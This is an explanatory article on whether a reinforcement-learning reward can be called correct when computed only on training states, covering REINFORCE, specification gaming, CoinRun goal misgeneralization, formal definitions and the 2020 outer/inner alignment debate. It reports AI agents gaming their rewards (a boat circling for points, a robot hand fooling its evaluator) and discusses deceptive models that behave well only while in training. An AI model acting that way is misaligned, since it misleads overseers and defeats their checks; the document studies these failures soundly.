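# Whether a reward can be called correct when it is only ever evaluated on training states

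## What is a training reward, and on which states is it computed?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a video game, a robot's workspace or a conversation. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores what happened, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Researchers in AI safety often call a reward function correct or incorrect, meaning roughly that it does or does not express what its designer wanted. This raises a difficulty, because a reward function covers every possible situation, but a training run computes it only in the situations that come up during that run.

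### How rewards change a policy

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In a video game, it is the position of everything in the level. An action is a move the agent can make. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action, and it assigns a probability to each action in each state. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ.

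A reward function gives a number to each state, or to each step from one state to the next. The training reward, R, is the reward function that the developers use in training. The intended reward, R\*, would express what they want in every state. For most tasks of interest, nobody has written R\* down, and R is the developers' attempt at it.

An episode is one run of the agent from start to finish, and a trajectory is the record of its states, actions and rewards. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, often with later rewards given less weight. The trajectory determines the return, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, because each reward depends only on a state, an action and the next state.

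The aim of training is a policy with a high expected return. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 on which many later ones build, pursues that aim as follows. It runs the current policy for an episode and adds up the rewards to get the return G. For each action that the agent took, it works out which small change in θ would make that action more probable in that state. Then it moves θ in that direction, by an amount proportional to G:

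$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

Here α is a step size, and π(A | S) is the probability that the policy gives to action A in state S. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the update needs nothing else, because the environment's dynamics do not depend on θ and so drop out of the gradient. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the update raises the probability of actions that led to high returns and lowers that of actions that led to low ones.

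Suppose an agent starts at a fork. Turning right leads to room A, where the reward is 1, and turning left leads to room B, where the reward is some number x. The episode ends in either room. The policy has a single parameter θ and turns right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is one half when θ is 0. In the first episode, the agent turns right. The return is 1 and the derivative of the log-probability of a right turn is ½, so with a step size of 1 the update moves θ from 0 to 0.5. The probability of a right turn is now about 0.62. Because the agent didn't reach room B, the calculation doesn't use x, and the update would have been the same if x had been 0, 100 or −100.

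The objective depends on x because the expected return averages over both rooms. Its exact gradient at θ = 0 is (1 − x)/4, which strongly favors turning left when x = 100. But the algorithm uses a gradient estimated from sampled episodes, and this estimate does not depend on x until an episode enters room B. Each rewarded right turn makes such an episode less likely.

Many practical algorithms add a second network, the critic, which predicts the return from each state as a baseline for comparison. The critic gives an output for any state, but the algorithm fits it to rewards from the states visited in training. The same scheme applies to language models, where the actions are the pieces of text that the model produces and developers estimate the gradient from sampled responses, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal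 Misgeneralization* that for many of these algorithms the training data are the transitions (state, action, reward, next state) that enter the update.

Some algorithms also plan ahead and compute the reward on states they have only simulated. These states count as visited here, because a visited state is any state on which training computed the reward, whether or not the agent reached it.

The policy still covers unvisited states, because a neural network gives action probabilities for any input. An update made on one state also shifts the probabilities on others. The agent's behavior in an unvisited state therefore depends on the rewards it received elsewhere, on chance, and on the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm (their built-in tendency to settle on some solutions over others), but not on the value of R in that state.

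### Where the numbers come from

In the simplest case, R is a program, such as a few lines of code that return 10 when a game character touches a coin and 0 otherwise. Programs suit games and other tasks where a computer can detect success.

Many tasks are easier to judge than to define. For these, developers collect human judgements, often comparisons between two outputs, and train another neural network, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model's predictions then serve as the training reward. Developers can also skip the reward model and use live human ratings directly in the update.

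Two hypothetical systems in the safety literature both write pull requests (proposed changes to a body of software) but get their rewards differently. In the case Shah and colleagues describe, human programmers compare pairs of pull requests, and the comparisons train a reward model. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), programmers review the code, and the system's reward depends on how many of its pull requests go into use. The reviewers' decisions feed directly into that reward, with no model in between. A program or a reward model returns a number for any input it is given, whereas a live rating does not exist until a person gives it.

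Human judgement also introduces errors. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, so the human evaluator thought the hand was grasping it. They add that a reward model can also go wrong by generalizing poorly from sound judgements.

### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

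The robot hand is an instance of specification gaming, in which an agent earns a high training reward by behaviour that the designer did not want. Krakovna and colleagues give another example, in which the designers wanted a red Lego block stacked on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions* describes the best-known case, a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The trained agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

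In all these cases, the reward function is wrong on states the agent visited during training. For example, when the agent flipped the block, the reward function gave that state a high reward, but the designer would have given it a low one if they had been watching.

Goal misgeneralization is a different failure, which Shah and colleagues define as a trained system competently pursuing an unintended goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. A robot that walks with perfect balance to the wrong building has misgeneralized its goal. Falling over on unfamiliar ground does not count, because the definition requires competence and the robot has failed to generalize its capabilities. Goal misgeneralization requires a proxy goal that calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but different behaviour in some other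 situations.

Shah and colleagues write that an agent can learn an undesired goal "even when the specification is correct", and a companion article by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) is titled *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. They consider the feedback correct because the agent had done what the designer wanted every time it received a reward in training. But the feedback was underspecified, because it fitted more than one goal. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper also distinguishes failures caused by incorrect feedback from those caused by underspecified feedback. Many researchers connect this distinction with the one between outer and inner alignment, though they disagree about the details.

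Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization by how a badly behaving agent scores on the training reward. The agent scores well if it is gaming its specification and poorly if it has a misgeneralized goal.

The test is harder to apply when the reward comes from people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that training may have included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training. Shah and colleagues concede that if the raters would have preferred the harmful answer, this is not goal misgeneralization.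 The diagnosis therefore depends on how raters would have judged answers that they may seldom have seen.

### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues gave the first empirical demonstration of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to a single coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) had introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen before.

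In the version that Langosco and colleagues used, touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and every other reward is 0. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Their standard training run lasted 200 million time steps and covered 100,000 automatically generated levels, which varied a great deal in layout and difficulty. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen, and it became good at these levels.

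For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random accessible place in each level. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent moving right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible would miss it. Their agent missed it somewhat less often, so the coin may have had a slight influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found almost no difference in reward between levels with a visible coin and levels with an invisible one. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent of the same kind and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude baseline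 that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards could explain the gap. They scored their agent differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the percentages do not apply to the original experiment, but all three results make it unlikely that the agents had a goal of reaching the coin.

It is unclear whether the agent instead learned to "go to the end of the level", as is usually said. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's critic predicted high returns near the end wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was in view. They then made the wall permeable. If the agent's goal had been to reach the wall, it should have stopped there, but in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

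The researchers also trained agents on levels in which the coin was sometimes in a random place. With random coins in just 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralization in the test became much rarer, and more random coins reduced it further. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by letting the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, after which the agent went for coins wherever they were. A little variety is not always enough, as Langosco and colleagues found in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese that training had always put in the top right corner. When they widened the region in which the cheese could appear, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Later work, such as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), has used training methods that seek out the rare levels on which the two goals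 lead to different behavior, which prevents the failure in some cases.

All the CoinRun training runs used the same reward program, which gave 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. Placing the coin at random changed only the states on which training computed the reward.

It is hard to say what was correct about the original CoinRun reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) counts the goal as correctly specified because collecting the coin brings a reward and nothing else does. That is true of the program, but in the original training levels the agent also received a reward if and only if it reached the end. Armstrong and colleagues write this as an equation between the reward for the coin and the reward for getting to the right on those levels. If a programmer had replaced the coin rule with "give 10 for reaching the end of the level, and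 stop" before training began, the learning algorithm would have received the same numbers at every step and, with the same random seeds, would have produced the same policy.

Yet nobody would call the replacement a correct reward for collecting coins. The two programs differ only on levels where the coin is not at the end, and the original training run computed neither of them on such levels. Langosco and colleagues did run the coin program on such levels in the test, and they concluded from the low score that the goal had misgeneralized. If the coin reward was correct and the end-of-level reward was not, the difference must lie in states that did not influence the agent. If only the states visited in training count, both rewards were correct, and so was any other rule that gave the same numbers on the training levels.

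## In what senses can a reward be correct?

A reward function is correct if it agrees with the intended reward, R\*. A claim that a reward is correct is incomplete until it specifies the states on which the two must agree and what counts as agreement. In CoinRun, for example, a rule that rewards reaching the coin and one that rewards reaching the end of the level are both correct only if levels with a moved coin don't count.

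### Three sets of states

Write S for the set of all possible states and V for the visited states, on which training computed R. Write D for the deployment distribution, which gives each state the probability that the system meets it in use. Then:

- R has visited-state correctness if R(s) = R\*(s) for every s in V.
- R has all-state correctness if R(s) = R\*(s) for every s in S.
- R has deployment correctness if R(s) = R\*(s) on the states that D makes likely.

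To make "likely" precise, one can choose a small tolerance δ and require that

$$\Pr_{s \sim D}\left[R(s) \neq R^*(s)\right] \le \delta$$

When δ = 0, the two rewards must agree on every state the system has any chance of reaching. If rewards are assigned to steps instead of states, the same definitions apply to steps.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses "masking" to mean letting a reward vary freely on some set of steps while holding it fixed on the rest. R has visited-state correctness exactly when it can be obtained from R\* by masking the unvisited steps.

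D is harder to specify than V or S, because the states a system encounters depend on what it does. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where it earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster the more of them remained. At first the agent rarely chopped anything, and the world usually held ten trees. As it got better at chopping, it cleared most of its worlds completely and then spent a long period in states with almost no trees and almost no reward. The environment had not been changed, but a list of likely states based on the early agent's experience would have left out the cleared worlds.

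### A worked example

Suppose a robot crosses a grid to reach a target. The intended reward gives +1 for each move that ends on the target, +0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass and −10 for lava. The training maps contain no lava. The terrains and the first three numbers come from an experiment in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), but the lava reward is hypothetical.

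Three candidate training rewards match R\* on target, dirt and grass, and differ only on lava. The table shows which senses of correctness each satisfies, assuming that the robot meets each terrain in proportion to its share of the map and that δ is 1%.

| Candidate | Reward for lava | Visited-state correctness | All-state correctness | Deployment correctness, 5% of cells lava | Deployment correctness, no lava |
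|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 0 | yes | no | no | yes |
| C | +100 | yes | no | no | yes |

Candidates B and C are correct in the same senses, although B ignores lava and C gives the robot a large reward for driving into it. The last two columns differ only in the deployment map, and that difference changes whether B and C are correct in deployment, even though the rewards stay the same.

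### Equal values or the same behaviour

In the table, two rewards agree when they give the same numbers. But a designer mostly cares about what the robot does, and rewards with different numbers can favour the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues define agreement more generally, using a function f that computes whatever matters from a reward function. Two rewards R and R\* agree if f(R) = f(R\*). The function f might return the reward itself, the set of optimal policies (those with the highest expected return), or a ranking of trajectories.

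An example with ten moves shows how the readings differ. On each move the robot goes to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and it collects the reward of the cell where it ends up. The target is three moves away in a straight line, one other cell is lava, and the rest are dirt. If the straight route is clear, the robot collects 0.1 twice and then +1 on each of the remaining eight moves, for a return of 8.2. The next table gives the best plan under each candidate and that plan's return under the same candidate.

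| Position of the lava | A (lava −10) | B (lava 0) | C (lava +100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves from the start, away from the target | straight to the target, 8.2 | straight to the target, 8.2 | into the lava to stay, 900.1 |
| On the straight route, one cell before the target | around the lava, 6.4 | through the lava, 8.1 | into the lava to stay, 900.1 |
| More than ten moves away | straight to the target, 8.2 | straight to the target, 8.2 | straight to the target, 8.2 |

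How wrong a reward can be without changing the robot's behaviour depends on the map as well as on the reward. When the lava lies away from the target, B's reward for it is wrong by 10 points, yet the robot behaves exactly as it would under R\*. Any lava reward below 0.9 has the same result, because sitting in lava beats going to the target only above that level. When the lava blocks the straight route, a detour takes two extra moves and is worthwhile only if the lava reward is below −1.7. Even C is harmless if the robot can't reach the lava in time.

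One kind of change is harmless on every map. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that developers can add a potential-based shaping term without changing the optimal policies. Such a term takes any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and rewards the agent for the change in potential at each step:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

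Here a is the action, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out how the terms cancel along a trajectory. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so after T steps only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) remains. In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, which the agent's choices don't affect.

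Suppose γ = 1 and the robot's potential Φ is 5 on dirt and 0 elsewhere. The robot gains 5 points whenever it moves onto dirt from another terrain and loses them when it leaves. In tasks that end, the potential must also count as zero at the end. Otherwise the robot would step off the target onto dirt on its last move, because that move would earn 5.1 points instead of 1.

If a correct reward must have the same values as the original, the shaped reward is wrong at many visited steps, even though it favours the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the favoured behaviour unchanged. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by shaping and positive scaling. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies wherever the agent starts and however its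 actions affect the world. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

Saying that two rewards favour the same behaviour in one environment is a much weaker claim than saying they are equal. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is reachable, the agent correctly goes there. If A becomes unreachable in deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. A claim that two rewards favour the same behaviour must therefore specify the environment, unlike a claim that they are equal.

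Other definitions rely on order. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, calls a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the preference ordering of the true reward. This works well when the episode ends after a single output, since the best output stays the best, but less well when rewards add up over many steps. For example, a lava reward of −0.3 would keep the four terrains in the same order, with lava last, but the robot would drive through lava on the blocked route because its return would be 7.8, against 6.4 for the detour.

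A reward also isn't correct just because its values are close to those of the true reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the goal earns a large reward M but then keeps the agent for a very long time in a state that earns nothing. If the training reward also gives M/20 per step at an intermediate stage, the policy with the highest average reward stays at that stage and never reaches the goal.

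Equal values on V do not even ensure that the two rewards favour the same behaviour on V. The agent at the fork in the previous section had visited room A but not room B. Suppose R\* gives 0 in room B and R gives 100. The two rewards agree on every visited state, including the fork, but they favour opposite turns there. The trained agent may still turn towards room A, because training does not necessarily produce an optimal policy for R. According to Skalse and colleagues, demonstrations by an optimal agent leave the reward almost unconstrained on states that the agent doesn't visit, except that it must not make leaving the demonstrated path worthwhile.

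### Some optimal policy or every optimal policy

A reward can have several optimal policies, and they need not all be acceptable. Write OPT(R) for the set of policies that are optimal under R. "R favours the intended behaviour" could mean that some policy in OPT(R) is also optimal under R\*, or that every policy in OPT(R) is:

$$\text{some:}\quad \mathrm{OPT}(R) \cap \mathrm{OPT}(R^*) \neq \varnothing \qquad\qquad \text{every:}\quad \mathrm{OPT}(R) \subseteq \mathrm{OPT}(R^*)$$

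The two conditions differ when policies tie for the highest return. On the map with the blocked route, a lava reward of exactly −1.7 gives both the detour and the drive through the lava a return of 6.4. Both are then optimal, but only the detour is intended, because driving through the lava destroys the robot. The reward gives the learning algorithm no basis for choosing between them.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) adopt the "every" condition in *Value Alignment Verification*. They study how a person could test whether a robot's behaviour is optimal by the person's own standards, assuming that the robot acts optimally for some reward of its own. They contrast the "every" condition with an older construction, the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere belongs to that set for every policy, since all behaviour earns the same. It therefore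 always meets the "some" condition, but it fails the "every" condition whenever one policy is worse than another under R\*.

The "every" condition requires policies that are optimal under R to be optimal under R\*, but not the reverse. If R\* rewards two targets equally and R rewards only one of them, R excludes some good policies but doesn't make a bad one optimal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses the same one-way condition to classify game levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every optimal policy for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so training on it can never penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy optimally.

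Neither condition measures the size of the loss. On the blocked route, B and C both fail, but under R\*, B's plan of driving through the lava has a return of −1.9, while C's plan of staying in the lava has a return of −89.9. The detour has a return of 6.4. Brown and colleagues account for the size of the loss by calling a policy ε-value aligned if its expected return from every state is within ε of the best possible.

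Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the best possible return is not always the most informative comparison, because a suboptimal agent can still do some good. They also compare performance with the value attained if nobody deploys an agent. Suppose that value is 0 here. A robot that waits on dirt for four moves and then takes the detour has a return of 2.8, which is well short of optimal but better than no robot. The plans that B and C favour are both worse than no robot.

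### How the three senses relate

If correctness means equal values, all-state correctness implies the other two senses, because S includes V and the states in D. Neither of the other two implies all-state correctness. When no map contains lava, Candidate C has both visited-state and deployment correctness, even though it assigns lava the wrong reward.

Visited-state correctness guarantees deployment correctness only if at most a share δ of deployment falls outside the visited states V. R may happen to be right outside V, as A is about lava, but its values on V don't guarantee this, since B and C are equally right on V and wrong about lava.

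Deployment correctness does not imply visited-state correctness either. Suppose developers train a robot with candidate C on maps that contain lava, then deploy it only where there is none. C has deployment correctness, since it agrees with R\* on everything the robot meets in use, but it lacks visited-state correctness. The robot may still behave badly, because its training rewarded it for finding lava and it may go looking for some. Deployment correctness does not take into account the training that produced the policy.

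If correctness means favouring the same behaviour, equal values on all states are enough, because they imply the same optimal policies in any environment built from those states. Equal values on V guarantee this in the training environment only if the agent cannot reach any state outside V, as the fork shows. The lava-free training maps meet that condition if training visits every kind of cell in them.

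### Why frequency matters once agreement is averaged

If the two rewards must agree at every state, disagreement at a single state makes a reward incorrect, however rare that state is. The tolerance δ relaxes this requirement by letting the rewards disagree up to a set fraction of the time. With δ at 5% instead of 1%, all three candidates would have deployment correctness on the map with 5% lava, including the one that assigns lava a reward of 100.

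An average takes the size of the error into account as well. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the average gap between the two rewards over the steps that a policy π takes, which for rewards on states is

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho^\pi}\left[\,|R(s) - R^*(s)|\,\right]$$

where ρ^π is the distribution of states that π visits. If 5% of the visited states are lava, the average gap is 0.5 for B and 5.5 for C. If only 0.1% are lava, the gaps fall to 0.01 and 0.11, and a tolerance of 0.05 would admit B but not C. The rewards for lava are as wrong as before, but the error now has less weight.

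An error in the reward is sometimes harmless because it affects only rare outputs. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified model of language-model training with one prompt, a finite set of possible outputs and exact gradients. They compared training on the true reward with training on a reward that differs from it only on outputs the initial model rarely produces. The two policies stay close throughout training if those outputs are improbable enough at the start, but the permitted probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The researchers also proved that some errors help. For example, giving a mediocre output too low a reward can keep the model from settling on it and speed up its progress towards a better one.

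Training can also miss an important difference between two goals if few training levels reveal it. A theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* concerns training levels where a proxy goal and the true goal require different behavior. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, failing completely on 1% of the training levels lowers a policy's average return by at most 0.01. If training stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy. If pursuing the proxy can lose more than 0.5 on each of 90% of deployment levels, that policy can lose more than 0.45 on average.

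Averages are also a problem because an agent may seek out the states where the reward is wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, illustrate this with the boat race, where the observed and true rewards match on most trajectories but not in the loop that the boat found. They reject the assumption that the two rewards never differ by more than some small amount, because all their examples violate it, and instead limit the number of states where the reward can be wrong. Even then, an agent can spend most of its time in those few states. A robot that follows candidate C's best plan into reachable lava spends nine of its ten moves there, so its average gap is 99, not the 5.5 calculated from the map.

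Gleave and colleagues quantify this dependence. Their distance between two rewards, called EPIC, removes differences due to shaping and then measures how well the rewards correlate over a chosen "coverage distribution" of steps. If π\* is optimal under R\* and π_R is optimal under R, the return that π_R loses under R\* satisfies

$$G_{R^*}(\pi^*) - G_{R^*}(\pi_R) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R^*\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R^*, R)$$

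For every step, the factor K times the step's coverage probability must be at least the probability that either policy takes that step at any given time. A policy that settles in a lava cell takes the same step again and again with probability 1. If that step has 5% of the coverage, K must be at least 20, and if it has 0.1%, K must be at least 1,000. *STARC* (2023) objects to this bound because a small EPIC distance does not limit the reward lost relative to the total available, which is what matters in practice. The bound also requires coverage of every step that the two policies might take. If the coverage distribution comes from training maps without lava, no finite K exists for a policy that enters lava, so the bound guarantees nothing.

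## Which sense do alignment researchers use?

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, seldom say which states they mean when they call a reward correct. They more often argue about whether a failure was an outer alignment failure (roughly, a wrong reward) or an inner alignment failure (roughly, a policy that did not pursue what the reward was meant to convey). Their answer usually depends on which sense of correctness they assume. A long exchange under a blog post in late 2020 showed how much those assumptions differed.

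### Wentworth's argument

The post was John Wentworth's *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). At the time, discussion of inner alignment centred on trained models that search for actions to serve an objective of their own. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that Evan Hubinger co-wrote, called such a model a mesa-optimizer and defined inner alignment as agreement between its objective and the training objective. Wentworth argued that many failures blamed on mesa-optimizers are really outer alignment failures.

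Wentworth's main example treats evolution as the training process and reproductive fitness as the reward. A virus that evolved to spread among the rodents of one Pacific island may spread badly on the mainland. The virus has no objective of its own, so a wrong objective in the virus cannot explain the failure. Similarly, wanting birth control pills reduces fitness now but did not in the ancestral environment, where the pills did not exist. Wentworth calls both cases outer failures because fitness in the old environment was a poor proxy for fitness in the new one. He classes masturbation as an inner failure because it was available all along and, he supposes, evolution had not finished optimizing.

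Behind these verdicts is a demanding definition. Outer alignment holds only if every system that performs well in the training environment also performs well in deployment, and a single exception is enough for failure. Wentworth then defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected reward on the training distribution:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\sum_t R(S_t)\Big]$$

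Suppose training produces a policy that behaves badly in deployment. If that policy is optimal in the sense of the formula, the objective gives its top score to a bad policy, and outer alignment has failed. If it is not optimal, the training algorithm failed to find a higher-scoring policy. So if outer alignment holds, bad behaviour can only come from imperfect optimization.

Wentworth applies this to deceptive models, which behave well in training only because they have detected that they are being trained. If such a model earns the maximum training reward, he blames the objective. The remaining inner problem, in his view, is a model that exploits weaknesses in the training algorithm, as some genes raise their own chances of being inherited at the organism's expense.

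The argument works only if outer alignment requires every optimal policy to be good. On the original CoinRun levels, a policy that heads for the coin and one that heads for the end of the level can earn the same reward, so both can be optimal. If outer alignment required only one optimal policy to be good, training could produce the policy that heads for the end of the level without any fault in the objective or the optimizer. Wentworth does require every optimal policy to be good, since his definition covers all systems.

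His two cases are also less informative about real training runs than they seem. Neural networks almost never reach an exact optimum, so nearly every trained policy belongs to the second case, including the CoinRun agent. But better optimization on the same levels would not have favored the coin over the wall. Showing that a policy was suboptimal therefore doesn't rule out a flaw in the objective.

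What counts as "the optimizer failed" also depends on the subscript "train" in the formula, which is the source of much of the disagreement in the comments. If the average covers deployment states as well, the logic still holds, but "the optimizer failed" then includes cases where the policy was perfect on every state it met in training.

### The replies

Richard Ngo objected that Wentworth's definition makes practically every problem an outer failure, because training environments never match deployment exactly and developers can't simulate every danger beforehand. He added that most plausible threats involve a system gaining access to capabilities it did not have in training. The definition also covers the mix of training data, so even a problem that did appear in training would count as an outer failure if it was too rare for the optimizer to remove.

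Wentworth replied in the same thread that the two environments need not match, as long as the training procedure is robust to the shifts that matter. He mentioned methods that learn the causal structure of their environment. He conceded more than he acknowledged, because an architecture that generalizes well only makes training unlikely to produce a bad system, while his definition counts an outer failure if any such system exists, and one nearly always does. Another commenter gave an extreme example in which every training input carries a 0 and every deployment input carries a 1. Under the definition, that difference alone is an outer failure, since a system could behave well only when it sees a 0. Ngo's objection therefore succeeds against the definition as written. To avoid it, Wentworth would have to restrict "any system" to systems that the training procedure is likely to produce.

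Ngo thought that Wentworth was judging an objective together with an environment, while he himself took outer alignment to concern the objective alone. On what Ngo called the conventional view, bad behaviour is an outer problem if the training reward function, or a natural generalization of it, would have scored that behaviour highly. It is an inner problem if the agent is a mesa-optimizer and chose the behaviour to further its own goals. If neither holds, it is a robustness problem rather than an alignment problem. Applying this test can require scoring behaviour that training never scored, and somebody has to decide which generalization of the reward function is the natural one.

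Hubinger, whose definition Wentworth had taken as his starting point, also judges the objective alone. An earlier version of that definition, quoted in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, calls a loss function (a score that training tries to minimize) outer aligned at optimum if all the models that perform optimally on it are aligned with our goals. It does not specify the data on which they must be optimal, so readers could assume different data. In his comments under Wentworth's post, Hubinger specified perfect optimization and unlimited data, by which he meant all data from deployment as well as training. For reinforcement learning, he said, a policy should be optimal in the Markov decision process of deployment, the formal model of the states, actions and consequences that the system will face. This is close to deployment correctness, but it tests whether every optimal policy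 behaves well rather than whether the reward has the right values.

Hubinger and Wentworth therefore classify deception differently. A deceptive model must at some point act against its developers. If the data include that situation and the objective is good, the model loses reward there and cannot be optimal, so Hubinger always counts deception as an inner failure. Wentworth counts it as an outer failure whenever the deceptive model was optimal in training.

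Wentworth objected that "unlimited data" doesn't specify how much of the data comes from deployment. The optimal strategy for a mixture with 25% training data can differ from the one for a mixture with 98%, because a system that maximizes an average will sacrifice performance on rare inputs to do better on common ones. Hubinger held that the proportion doesn't matter in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, because a perfectly optimal model has to be right on every input, however rare.

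Wentworth's counterexample was a system for predicting cancer from MRI scans. A scan does not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, so with unlimited data the same image would appear for some patients with cancer and some without. The system could only guess the more frequent outcome, which might differ between training and deployment. The example shows that "unlimited data" is not precise enough on its own. It does not undermine Hubinger's version for reinforcement learning, because the deployment process determines how often each state occurs.

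Rohin Shah, later a lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, preferred a weaker definition of outer alignment, under which a reward is outer aligned if it incentivizes good behaviour on the training distribution. Whether the learned policy also behaves well in deployment is a matter of inner alignment, or robustness. For Shah, only good behaviour in deployment ultimately matters, and a reward that is right in training is useful because it helps achieve that. If developers could achieve it another way, he would not mind the lack of outer alignment.

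Shah's reasons were largely practical. Under Hubinger's definition, anyone defending an outer alignment method has to argue about every situation that could come up, and Shah preferred to leave any such requirement to inner alignment. His own definition concerns only behaviour in training, so it is easier to check and closer to what existing methods guarantee. It is nearly the same as visited-state correctness, but the training distribution is slightly wider than the set of visited states. In CoinRun, for example, the distribution includes levels that the generator could have produced but didn't. Shah also saw a danger in testing only on training data, because a reward that gives +100 for lava could pass if the training maps contain no lava.

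Another commenter required only that at least one optimal model be aligned. Suppose every exit door is red in the training mazes, but other mazes have doors of other colours. A reward for reaching the exit is the right objective, and the commenter calls it an inner failure if the agent learns to seek red things instead. A reward for reaching red things would be an outer failure, because it trains the wrong behaviour for mazes where the door is blue. The commenter thought that finding an objective whose optimal policies all generalize well was practically impossible. With the weaker requirement, developers can at least discuss whether to change the objective or the data.

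But the training mazes aren't enough to draw this distinction. If the door is the only red thing in them, an agent that seeks exits is optimal under the red reward too, so the red reward also has a good optimal policy. The red reward fails only when someone evaluates it on a maze with a blue door. The commenter conceded that the easiest way to fix an inner failure may sometimes be to change the objective, which is another weakness. Hubinger rejected the weaker requirement and kept his own, that all optimal models be aligned.

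The exchange ended in partial agreement. Wentworth added a note to his post saying that Hubinger and Ngo define generalization errors as inner alignment failures, not outer ones. He thought the division was reasonable but the names were misleading. He revised his conclusion to say that a system is aligned if it has outer alignment, no generalization error and full optimization. His original claim had included generalization in outer alignment.

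The note overstated how far the others agreed. Ngo wanted to reserve "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers, because otherwise the term would include every failure of capability or robustness. Hubinger did not think outer and inner alignment together cover every alignment problem. Hubinger's *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, published on 9 November 2020, gives formal definitions and a diagram of how the terms relate.

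### What training actually rewarded

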